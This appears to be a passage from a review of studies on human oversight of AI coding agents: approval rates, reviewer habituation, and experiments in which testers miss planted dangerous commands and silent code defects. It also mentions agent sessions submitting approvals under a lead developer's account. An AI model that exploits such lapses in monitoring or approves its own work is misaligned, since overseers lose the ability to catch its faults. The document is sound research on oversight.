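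The agent's record justifies a high approval rate more easily than it justifies broad rules. Fifty harmless Python scripts are evidence about similar scripts, but the rule they encourage also covers a script that changes the shop's customer database. Dodge's sampling plan returns to full inspection after a fault, while an allow-rule stays in force until the user remembers to change it. A narrower rule, such as one allowing only a tool that tidies code layout, would fit the evidence better. However, users may reasonably decide that narrow rules save too few prompts, or they may be working somewhere the agent can do little damage. The logs can't rule out either possibility.

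### When the default changes

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for manual approval by default. Some of the rise in auto-approval from 20% to over 40% may therefore come from people who wanted fewer prompts from the start but took a while to change the setting, as Anthropic acknowledges. These users may not have come to trust the agent more.

Auto mode is now the default on several plans, so later figures will have the opposite problem, because a new user who accepts the default hasn't necessarily learned to trust the agent. Switching back to manual approval will be more informative because it takes a deliberate choice.

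Approval rates from before and after the change won't be comparable either. Anthropic says auto mode returns to manual approval if its screening model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The remaining prompts will tend to come from sessions where something already looks wrong, so users will probably refuse a larger share of them even if they are no more careful than before.

### Who is still there after 750 sessions

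People who reach 750 sessions are not a random sample of those who start, so the average auto-approval rate could rise without anyone changing their habits. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 new users, 800 consistently auto-approve 10% of their sessions and 200 consistently auto-approve 60%, so the average is 20%. If only 100 of the 800 and 150 of the 200 reach 750 sessions, the average among those who remain is 40%.

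This requires the less cautious users to be six times as likely to continue. That is a large difference, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole rise, but a smaller difference could explain part of it. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published its results on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, weekends included. Auto-approve may help people reach that number, because they can run more sessions when they don't have to answer prompts.

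People who struggle with the agent are probably more likely to stop using it. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, people who appeared to be novices at a task abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. The study Measured abandoned sessions rather than users who quit the tool, and it rated expertise at the task rather than time spent using Claude Code. But if people who struggle do quit more often, the remaining users will have had better results from the beginning, and more reason to approve the agent's actions.

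Developers who keep using an agent also learn what to ask for. RDEL reports that developers who planned before asking an agent to write code accepted more of the results. A developer who has learned to describe a discount bug precisely will get a better fix than one who writes "checkout is broken", and can approve fixes more often without lowering their standards.

The kind of work also changed between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic reports that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the combined share for writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%. If people are more willing to let an agent work unattended on a report than on a bug, this shift would raise auto-approval even if their willingness stayed the same for each kind of task.

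### Experience or better models

Agents also improved during these studies. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The drop in interventions may reflect fewer mistakes by the agent rather than less scrutiny by users.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile length of Claude Code turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic argues that better models only partly explain this growth in autonomy, because it was smooth, and model improvements alone should have caused a jump at each release. It lists growing trust as one possible reason, alongside more ambitious tasks and product improvements.

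Later data do show changes around new releases. Jellyfish Research found that the longest turns held steady at about 70–100 minutes with Claude Opus 4.6, rose above 150 minutes soon after people began using Opus 4.7, and then settled near 90. In *The Pulse*, Gergely reports an even faster change in Cursor's usage data, where the share of AI-written changes saved to a project without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a month. Gergely describes these figures as shares of changes in one place and of developers in another, and links the jump to the release of Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

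A month is too short for most users to have built a long record with a new model. They may have tried it on a few hard problems, relied on published test results, or followed other developers. The change may have been justified if the new models were much better, but the trust wasn't earned through long experience with the same agent. Gergely also treats the absence of a manual step as evidence that developers no longer check the code, although some may have reviewed it later in a pull request.

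A company could separate the effect of experience from that of model improvements by keeping some users on an unchanged model for several months. To account for selection, it could follow everyone who signed up in a given week and report how those who later quit had behaved before quitting. The published curves for Copilot and Claude Code don't use either method, so they can't show how much of the rise comes from trust.

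Such a study would still measure only what people clicked, so it couldn't show what they read. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. These developers would look careless in a log of permission prompts, even though they reported reading the code.

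## Review records for agent-written pull requests

Usage logs show that experienced developers let agents act with fewer approval prompts, but they may still review the finished pull request. That review leaves a fuller record than a click on a prompt does. GitHub stores each review's author, time, verdict and comments, so researchers can follow the same reviewer for months.

*Habituation at the Gate*, by Yu and colleagues, provides the most direct field evidence on whether people relax their scrutiny as they gain experience with coding agents. It uses AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that agents submitted to GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. The dataset covers January to July 2025 and contains 16,895 human reviews by 2,494 people. Yu and colleagues kept only the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. These reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews, with a median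 of 17 each, and 52 of them wrote 50 or more.

### More approvals and fewer comments

Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in chronological order, including those that only left a comment, and split them at the midpoint. Approvals made up 30.1% of the reviews in the early halves and 36.8% in the late halves. They also divided the reviews into ten groups by how far along they came in each reviewer's sequence, and the approval rate differed more between the first and last groups than between the two halves.

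| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requests for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of inline comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Inline comments are those that a reviewer attaches to particular lines of code. Their number fell by 22%.

Between the two halves, 52% of the reviewers raised their approval rate, 28% lowered it and 20% did not change. Chance could explain most of these individual shifts. If a reviewer with 17 reviews always had a one in three chance of approving, the difference between the two halves would have a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points, close to the 25 points in the data. The records are good evidence that approvals rose on average, but they can't show which reviewers changed.

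The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think the extra hours were mostly waiting time. GitHub doesn't record when a reviewer starts and stops reading, so the time reviewers spent reading the code could have gone up or down.

### Several reviews for one pull request

The 30% approval rate from Yu and colleagues is a share of reviews, and one pull request can go through several. If the colleague at the shop comments twice on the discount fix and then approves it, the record contains three reviews and an approval rate of 33%, compared with 100% if the colleague approves it immediately. The 30% rate therefore doesn't mean that reviewers turned down most of the agents' work. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) examined 7,156 closed pull requests from the same dataset and found that developers had merged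 69.3% of them.

The share of reviews that were approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Reviewers may have become easier to satisfy, or the agents' code may have needed fewer corrections. Some reviewers may have started putting all their objections into one review instead of spreading them over several.

The number of reviews per pull request also differs greatly between agents. Pinna and colleagues counted an average of 4.94 for Copilot and 1.39 for OpenAI's Codex. If every pull request ended with exactly one approval, approvals would make up 20% of reviews for Copilot and 72% for Codex, whatever standards the reviewers applied. A reviewer whose project switched from Copilot to Codex would then seem much more lenient.

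Much of the 22% decline in comments per review could have occurred without anyone commenting less on the changes they objected to. Reviewers whose approval rate rose more also tended to cut their comments more (a correlation of −0.556), which Yu and colleagues see as a sign of declining effort. But an approval needs no comment, while reviewers usually have to explain an objection. Suppose approvals never came with inline comments and all other reviews averaged 1.4, from the first tenth to the last. The rise in approvals alone would then lower comments per review from 1.01 to 0.81, a drop of 20%. The real effect is smaller because some approvals do come with comments.

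*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* sorted the human comments in the same dataset and found that about 26% of those on agent pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failing check, rather than criticism. The figure was 1.6% for human-written pull requests in the same projects. A reviewer who learns to give an agent one clear instruction instead of three will write fewer comments while reading just as closely.

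### Calendar time, size, agents and human authors

Yu and colleagues tested several other explanations for the rise in approvals. One was that approvals rose over time for everybody, regardless of experience. To test this, they fitted a statistical model for each reviewer that predicted approval from the date and the number of agent reviews the person had done so far. They could fit the model for only 343 reviewers because the other 57 had approved everything or nothing. On average, approval rose with experience and hardly changed with the date.

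Each person's experience increases with the date, so 17 reviews from one person are barely enough to separate the effects of the two. Averaging over hundreds of people helps, but experience may also improve the code. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in an average project, the person who had started the agent was the only human to review about 40% of the agent's merged pull requests. That person learns how to describe a bug so that the agent fixes it properly, so they would approve more often with experience even if they read the code just as closely.

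The agents' later changes might also have been easier to review. Yu and colleagues found that the median number of changed lines stayed about the same from month to month, but a two-line change to how a shop rounds prices can be harder to judge than a 200-line change to its help pages. The type of work is more informative, because Pinna and colleagues found that developers merged 82.1% of documentation changes but only 66.1% of new features. In their data, the share of new features grew by 8.1 percentage points for Copilot and 9.8 for Devin, Cognition's agent, which suggests that the work did not get easier for these two agents, the ones with the most repeat reviewers. This strengthens the case that something other than easier work raised approvals, though it could have been better code.

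If only one agent had improved, approvals should have risen only for that agent. Yu and colleagues therefore looked at 108 people who had reviewed at least two agents. Among those who had reviewed a given agent at least five times, approvals rose by 9.4 percentage points for Codex, 9.8 for Copilot and 8.7 for Devin. They fell by 10.3 points for Cursor, but that figure comes from only ten reviewers. Yu and colleagues take the similar increases as a sign that the reviewers had changed, though they stress that they had too little data for this comparison. Developers also updated all four agents during 2025, so the agents could have improved together.

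Among all repeat reviewers, only Copilot's increase in approval rate per review, 9.1 points, was statistically clear. Pinna and colleagues found no corresponding rise in the share of Copilot's pull requests that developers merged. Only Devin's share rose steadily, by about 0.77 percentage points a week. The two studies selected different pull requests, so their results need not match. Both results could also be true if reviewers approved Copilot's work after fewer rounds of comments, which would raise the approval rate per review without changing the share merged.

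The best of these checks compares agent-written pull requests with human-written ones. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of 6,618 human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers gave approval in 30.7% of reviews of agent-written pull requests and 37.8% of reviews of human-written ones. By June, the rate for human-written pull requests had dropped to 29.1%, and the rate for agent-written ones was about ten points higher. So reviewers had probably not become more lenient in general.

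Reviewers could still have been responding to better code from the agents, which would raise the agents' approval rate and leave the human rate unchanged. The mix of agents also changed. In the data that Pinna and colleagues used, pull requests from Copilot, Codex and Cursor begin only in May 2025, so the January figure mostly describes Devin and the June figure describes several agents. Developers may also have given agents the easy tasks and kept the hard ones, which would raise the agents' approval rate and lower the human rate. Yu and colleagues could not check whether the same reviewers treated agents and humans differently over time, because only 26 people had reviewed enough agent pull requests in both periods.

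### The inference to habituation

Yu and colleagues favour habituation combined with workload over the other explanations they considered. By habituation they mean that reviewers reflexively inspected less after repeated good experiences. They argue that reviewers who had only adjusted their trust would approve more but inspect as deeply as before, whereas the reviewers in the study also wrote fewer comments.

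A reviewer with perfectly calibrated trust also inspects less as an agent's estimated failure rate falls, so that assumption about rational reviewers is mistaken. In the earlier example with a $2,000 fault, the best reading time fell from 43 minutes to 20 after ten clean changes, a much larger drop than 22%. The example can't show that the repeat reviewers' decline was justified, because the records they had seen weren't clean. They asked for changes in one in nine of their earliest reviews. But Yu and colleagues, who argue that the decline was too large to be rational, don't calculate how large a rational decline would have been.

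Better code could also produce these figures, even if reviewers were just as careful as before. Requests for changes fell by half, from 11.2% to 5.6%, which would also happen if the agents made half as many mistakes. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they could not rule this out.

Existing records could provide a better test, because habituation and sensible updating would produce different patterns. A reviewer who has updated sensibly should reduce scrutiny most on changes that can do little harm, and read closely again after finding a serious fault, while one who approves by reflex would probably reduce it about as much on payment code as on help pages. GitHub stores the names of the changed files and the date of every request for changes, so researchers could look for both patterns. Yu and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

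The study recommends that teams rotate reviewers and have a second person look at long runs of approvals. A good agent will also produce such runs, so a team that audits them shouldn't assume that the reviewer was careless. The audit would be more useful if the second person recorded how many faults the first reviewer missed, because the study lacks that figure.

### The language of the comments

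If reviewers read less carefully, the comments they still write might become vaguer. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, tested this with 10,104 inline comments by the same group of repeat reviewers. They measured how varied the vocabulary was and how predictable the words were. They also counted references to specific code, such as file names and line numbers, and noted whether each comment asked a question, proposed an action or included code.

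None of the four measures declined significantly with experience. About 73% of comments in the first tenth contained a question, a proposed action or code, compared with 71% in the last. The average length was 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last. Excluding short comments did not change the result, so the quality of the reviewers' comments apparently did not decline even though they wrote fewer of them.

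This is evidence against the idea that reviewers commented without paying attention. It is weak evidence about the changes they approved without comment, which left no text to analyse. A reviewer could skim nine pull requests, then read the tenth carefully and write an excellent comment on it. The measures are also crude. Half of the comments had eleven words or fewer, and "why?" counts as constructive because it contains a question mark.

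Approvals shifted before the language of review comments did. Yu, Liu and Zhang had expected the language to deteriorate first, which would have given teams an early warning. They checked the order with a Granger test, which measures whether past values of one series improve predictions of another that already use its own past values. Changes in the approval rate predicted later changes in how often comments referred to specific code, but there was little sign of the reverse.

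This order does not show that one caused the other. To get a continuous series, Yu, Liu and Zhang divided each reviewer's history into 50 steps and pooled everyone's reviews at each step. A typical reviewer has only 17 reviews, so most steps contain none of that person's reviews. The order therefore applies to the pooled group and may not hold for any individual. References to code also showed no lasting decline, so the test predicted only short-term ups and downs.

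Yu, Liu and Zhang did find that individual reviewers' comments changed over time. They used a language model to convert each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A reviewer's later comments differed from the earlier ones more than they would have in a random order, and each reviewer's comments changed in a different direction. They suggest using this change to monitor habituation, but a reviewer's comments will also change when the project moves from login pages to payments. Their classifier, which classified sets of five comments as coming from the early or late part of a reviewer's history, was right 66% of the time, compared with 55% for always answering "late". Neither part is known to contain habituation, so the 66% measures only how well the classifier separates early comments from late ones.

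Yu and colleagues reported in the original study that approvals of human-written pull requests declined, but the follow-up found no clear direction in them. In both, only approvals of agent-written pull requests rose. Yu, Liu and Zhang acknowledge that this rules out only a general increase in leniency, and that the practical importance of the shift depends on defect rates they did not measure.

### Fewer merges without review

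Other records show review of agents' work becoming more common. Agarwal and colleagues followed 2,860 public GitHub projects until February 2026. In mid-2025, developers merged more than half of agent pull requests without recorded human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for human-written pull requests. The median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours.

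This finding and Yu and colleagues' can both be true, although Agarwal and colleagues present them as opposites. A project may start requiring a review for every agent change, and reviewers who have seen many of these changes may then approve them quickly. Agarwal and colleagues measure whether anyone reviewed a merged change, while Yu and colleagues examine the decisions of people who did. The periods studied also overlap only from about May to July 2025. Projects that first used agents that autumn appear only in the later figures and may have been more careful from the start.

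Projects that merged some changes without review seem to have chosen which kinds to skip. In these projects, 69% of the agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% of refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does, and 25% of bug fixes. This pattern is consistent with reviewers saving effort where a fault would do little harm. Skipping review of tests may be unwise, though, because a wrong test can let faults through in every later change that relies on it.

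Whether agents' pull requests get less independent review than humans' depends on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author. In an average project, someone other than the author reviewed 48% of merged human-written pull requests. For agent-written ones, the figure is about 65% if that developer counts as a reviewer and about 25% if they count as the author. Both choices are defensible, because the developer didn't write the code but may have already decided that the approach was right.

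The share of pull requests without a recorded review also depends on which projects are counted. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* reports no recorded review for 61% of agent pull requests, but the figure drops to 29% in projects where the study could also examine human-written pull requests. In those projects, 35% of the human-written ones had no recorded review. Yu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing each reviewer with their own earlier behaviour, which is the main strength of their study.

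### Workload at one company

The best evidence for a rival explanation, reviewer workload, comes from the company that He and colleagues followed. The load on each reviewer there roughly doubled after the company mandated doubling output with AI. Across 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, the share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share approved without comment stayed at around half, so most of the drop came from pull requests reviewed with a human-written comment, which fell from about 39% to about 21% of the total.

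The totals suggest that reviewers did not cut back, although these percentages make it look as if they did. The following table scales the company's figures to 100 pull requests and 10 reviewers in early 2025, assuming the percentages refer to the beginning and end of the same period.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewers | 10 | 15 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89 | 211 |
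| Pull requests with a human-written review comment | 39 | 65 |
| Pull requests with no human review | 11 | 99 |
| Commented pull requests per reviewer | 3.9 | 4.3 |

Each reviewer handled more pull requests than before and commented on a slightly larger number of them. The percentages could therefore have fallen because reviewers had a fixed amount of attention to spread over more work, even if they trusted the agents no more than before. Even so, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew ninefold.

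Reviewers also did not treat AI-made changes more leniently than others. After the mandate, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-made were as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. They drew slightly more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. But about 90% of pull requests had the label by the end, so reviewers may have stopped distinguishing between the two kinds and lowered their scrutiny of both.

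Careful review stayed slow. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a human-written comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company kept up by carefully reviewing a smaller share of its pull requests.

The share of the company's pull requests that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%, and late in the period the company began approving some changes automatically. A person who approves without comment after an AI reviewer has found no problems may be trusting that reviewer more than the agent that wrote the code. Automatic approval is a company decision, so it doesn't show how individual reviewers responded to experience, although a clean record may have influenced managers too.

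These figures may understate the decline in human review. He et al. removed accounts that behaved like bots, but an agent using a person's account would look human. At Bashi AI, Manji found that agent sessions had submitted all 86 approvals that GitHub recorded under the technical lead's account in less than three weeks.

Workload could also explain part of what Yu and colleagues saw. Reviewers in their study waited longer before reviewing, as they would if their backlog were growing. To test this, researchers could compare reviewers whose workload stayed the same as they gained experience with reviewers whose workload grew. If approvals rose equally in both groups, workload would be an unlikely cause. Neither study made this comparison, and He and colleagues did not track how many agent changes each reviewer had seen.

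An overloaded reviewer can be right to check less, even if they trust the agent no more than before. Time spent on one change delays the others, so each inspection costs more. If the $50 inspection comes to cost $100, the failure rate at which it pays for itself also doubles, from about 4.2% to 8.3%. But checking less is only the best a reviewer can do with the time available. The company can add reviewers or ask for fewer changes, and it may be losing more from missed faults than either would cost.

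### Reverts and later bug fixes

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes (reverts) fell slightly at the company He and colleagues followed. They interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

The share of pull requests that are reverts can fall while the number of reverts grows. He and colleagues estimate that, after adopting AI, each developer made 1.4 times as many reverts and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They also found that AI-labelled pull requests were less likely to be reverts, but this describes what people use AI for and does not mean that teams undo AI-written code less often.

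Besides silent defects, revert counts omit faults that a team discovers late and repairs in another way. Suppose the shop's discount fix rejects orders with two codes. Some customers leave without complaining, and a developer discovers the problem two months later. By then, other changes depend on the fix, so the developer corrects the faulty line instead of reverting the whole change. The revert count stays at zero, although the fault cost the shop money.

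He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes soon after a merge. Developers opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week of an AI-labelled pull request 5.3 percentage points more often than after other pull requests. But they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier. He and colleagues could not see whether a fix touched the same files. Their check covers only fixes by the same author within 14 days at most, and it would also miss the discount fault.

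Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed individual lines of code for up to a year in 182 open-source projects. Developers and agents changed or removed agent-written lines about as often as human-written ones, but bug fixes changed agent-written lines at a 51% higher rate (95% confidence interval 6% to 116%). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones.

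In the same data, revert rates did not differ significantly between agent-written and human-written code. Reverts were so rare that the confidence interval for agent-written lines ran from about half the human rate to three and a half times that rate, so the result does not rule out a real difference in quality. Agents' changes also introduced serious security-scanner warnings at 1.51 times the human rate per line of source code. A security hole can remain for years without causing a revert or a bug fix.

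Xia and Miller found that agent-written lines needed about 6% more later changes, relative to human-written lines, in projects that merged ten percentage points more of their pull requests without review. Review may prevent some of these changes. But projects that skip reviews probably differ in other ways, and the six project characteristics that Xia and Miller examined together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

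The bug-fix result is disputed because it depends on which later changes count as bug fixes. Xia and Miller classified changes with keyword rules and used a language model for unclear cases. They report that this method agreed almost perfectly with one author's labels for 100 changes. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, repeated the design on 854,139 lines from 215 projects and found that the result varied with how changes were classified. Language models agreed with human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other, while keyword rules did much worse.

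They also found that code from agents working under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, went unmodified for longer than human-written code. The code may have been good, or it may have contained silent defects that no one had looked for.

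## Experiments that plant faults in a coding agent's work

When researchers plant faults in an agent's code, they know what reviewers should find and can show the same fault to many people. They can therefore count the faults reviewers miss and rule out improvement in the agent's code, which they can't do with review records.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic published the largest of these experiments with its August 2026 announcement about auto mode. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one routine permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run even if approved.

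Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Late in a session, 5% of testers refused an obviously dangerous prompt, only slightly more than the share of all permission prompts that Claude Code users refuse, which is about 3%. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the share of harmless prompts that the testers refused, so some of the 5% could be people who refused a prompt now and then without reading it.

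Most of the misses had little to do with the fall in refusals during the session. Even early on, before a long run of harmless commands, testers refused the dangerous command only 17% of the time. If all the testers had refused at that rate, about 179 of them would have stopped the command instead of 143, and 874 would still have approved it. The testers may have trusted coding agents before they arrived, or may never have intended to read the prompts.

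### Trust, fatigue or different testers

The fall from 17% to 5% could come from learned trust, because a tester who has seen fifty harmless commands has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless. But answering fifty prompts also makes people tired and bored, and they would probably read less carefully even if several of the commands had been dangerous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

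An informal experiment shows that reviewers' attention can slip even when an agent has no clean record. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or block an agent's commands under a time limit. About 34% of the commands were threats, so players had no long run of harmless ones to reassure them. Wauters grouped the plays by how many commands the player completed and left out players who blocked everything. In every group, players improved over the first few commands and then missed more threats toward the end. They may have been tiring, or hurrying to score more points before time ran out.

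The players also missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes every file on the computer. Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of commands that the company considered clearly dangerous. The two sets of commands were different, and people who choose to play a security game probably know more about security than most. But the gap is large enough that many of Anthropic's testers could probably have recognised the danger if they had been looking for it. Wauters' players knew that threats were coming, and about one in three of the commands they saw was a threat.

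That alertness also led players to block safe commands. They blocked a routine one, which clears out old build files, 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. A developer who blocked this much real work would soon look for a way to turn off the prompts.

The third possible explanation for the fall is that different kinds of people saw the dangerous command early and late. Each of Anthropic's testers saw only one such command, so the study never measured the same person twice. Suppose careful testers refuse it 20% of the time and hasty ones 5%, however many prompts they have already seen. If 80% of the testers who saw it early were careful, and all of those who saw it late were hasty, the refusal rate would fall from 17% to 5%. Hasty testers could easily make up more of the late group, because they get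 through more prompts in the same time. Only an extreme split could produce the whole fall, but a milder one could produce part of it.

Anthropic does not explain how the study determined when the dangerous prompt appeared. Placing it at random would help, but a tester who finished after thirty prompts still could not see it after fifty. It would be fairer to include only testers who saw more than fifty prompts, and compare those who saw the dangerous one early with those who saw it late. Dangerous commands that appeared late were probably no harder to recognise, because Anthropic's automated checker blocked about the same share of dangerous commands at every session length.

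### The test environment and the product launch

At the rate used earlier, $50 for thirty minutes, a five-second look at a prompt costs about 14 cents. If only one command in a thousand were dangerous, and looking always revealed the danger, a look would be worth its cost whenever the damage would exceed about $140. A developer working on a shop's customer database should therefore keep reading prompts after fifty harmless ones, or have something else check them.

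The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if the agent deleted a folder, and approving everything may have been a sensible way to get through the session. Developers with something to lose might catch more dangerous commands. However, people tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated, and a real dangerous command may be less obvious than one chosen for a test, so developers might also miss commands that the testers caught.

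The testers' skills are also uncertain. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its article but developers in the chart's caption, quoted in Willison (2026). Someone who doesn't write software might read a dangerous command closely and still approve it because they don't know what it does. That would lower the overall refusal rate but wouldn't by itself explain why the rate was lower later in the session.

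Anthropic had a commercial interest in finding a low detection rate for human reviewers. It used the result to justify replacing most permission prompts with auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. It also promotes auto mode as a way to leave its models running for hours, and reports that business customers who adopt it produce about 25% more pull requests. An outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which gives some protection against bias, and Willison, who doubts other claims in the announcement, accepts that constant approval requests do not keep people safe. But Anthropic gives only approximate early and late rates and does not say how many testers each covers, so the low overall detection rate is much better supported than the size of the fall.

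### Silent faults in finished code

A fault in finished code can be harder to recognise on reading than a dangerous command, so a study of code has to separate people who didn't look from people who looked and saw nothing wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded what 36 people did as they checked an agent's work. The participants, aged 19 to 35, completed six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one that passed the supplied checks despite a silent defect, and one that visibly failed them, with a comment pointing out the problem.

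Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. According to their instructions, the checks covered only basic functionality, so passing them did not prove that the code met every requirement. In one task, the agent's code added up members' charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. In another, it merged two classes in the same room when one ended exactly as the next began.

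Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The agent visibly failed on one task in three, so they never saw a long run of successes. As with Anthropic's early prompts, people missed most of the planted faults before the agent's successes in the study could have earned much trust.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants checked the code beyond the required tests, but often their checks could not have exposed the fault. In 23 tasks they ran only general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 they investigated a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence of the defect. For example, a charge followed by an equal refund should leave a balance of zero, but the faulty code showed the full charge. Participants recognised what the evidence meant in 30 tasks and repaired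 the code in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways.

Participants were confident in most of the faulty code they handed in, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses (79%). Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked differed more between fixes and misses. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking almost a full point higher, on average, for the one they fixed. A reviewer may therefore know that a review was less careful than usual and still feel sure that the code is right.

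Participants also spent longer on the tasks where they succeeded, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 on the tasks where they failed. Repairing a fault takes time too, so this doesn't prove that slow reading finds more faults.

Other experiments have also found weak error detection alongside high confidence. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are statements about what should be true when a program runs. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave twelve people a new display for checking a web-browsing agent's work. They found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more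 accurate, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. In the same research, people who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by saying that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

These results limit how much of the problem complacency can explain. Programmers can study a faulty line and still accept it, whereas people in the gauge experiments could see any failure they looked at. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although the beginner and advanced groups had only six or seven people each. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If months of good results had made people careless, those who used agents most should have done worse, unless they had also become better at checking. But with only 36 people, the study would have missed a moderate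 effect in either direction.

### After participants saw their results

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). Between the rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had performed, so most learned that they had submitted faulty code.

| Share of silent-defect tasks in which participants | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required tests | 91.7% | 91.4% |
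| Examined risks specific to the task | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 41.7% | 57.1% |
| Recognised the defect | 30.6% | 54.3% |
| Fixed the defect | 27.8% | 51.4% |

After the feedback, participants did some extra checking about as often as before, but it led to a repair more often. Only the increases in recognising and fixing defects were statistically clear. In the first round, participants recognised the defect in 11 of the 15 tasks where they had produced evidence of it, compared with 19 of 20 in the second. The feedback may have made them take an odd result seriously instead of explaining it away. Their average confidence rating on silent-defect tasks barely changed, going from 4.17 to 4.09.

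Feedback worked differently in the picture-search experiments, where it tended to make people demand more evidence before they reported a rare target. Most of that feedback confirmed that a picture contained nothing. Here the faults were common, and the feedback revealed one that most participants had missed. A reviewer who learns only that another fifty changes caused no trouble is unlikely to benefit in the same way.

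The study doesn't prove that feedback caused the improvement, because every participant received feedback and no group practiced without it. By the second round, participants knew the interface better and had seen what kind of fault to expect. One said in an interview that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. The three conditions also came in the same order in both rounds, so an observant participant could have guessed which task hid the fault. Task difficulty is a less likely explanation, because Dissanayake and colleagues varied which set of tasks came first and accounted for differences between individual tasks.

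### One success after a failure

Overall, participants caught about the same share of silent defects after a visible failure (40%) as before one (38.9%). Dissanayake and colleagues had expected them to check the next task more closely after a visible failure. Such a failure breaks the agent's clean record, so it should make a sensible reviewer more careful.

Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when the agent completed one task correctly in between. If this difference is real, it is hard to defend as sound updating on the agent's record. With the Beta(1, 9) prior used earlier, one failure raises the estimated fault rate from 10% to 18%, and one success then lowers it only to 17%. A reviewer therefore has almost as much reason to look closely after that success as right after the failure.

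The evidence for it is thin. The 24 tasks come from twelve people and the 11 from six. Dissanayake and colleagues calculated that if the order made no difference, a gap this large would still appear about 4.6% of the time, which only just meets the usual standard for statistical significance. They made several exploratory comparisons, some of which will look significant by chance, and they describe the result as suggestive.

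The counts also disagree by one. A 40% detection rate in the 35 tasks after a visible failure means 14 detections, but the counts for the two groups, 12 and 1, add up to 13. If the missing detection belongs with the 11 tasks, that group's detection rate doubles to 18%. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, would then give a p-value of about 0.14, and the difference would no longer be statistically significant. If it belongs with the other 24, the contrast becomes slightly stronger.

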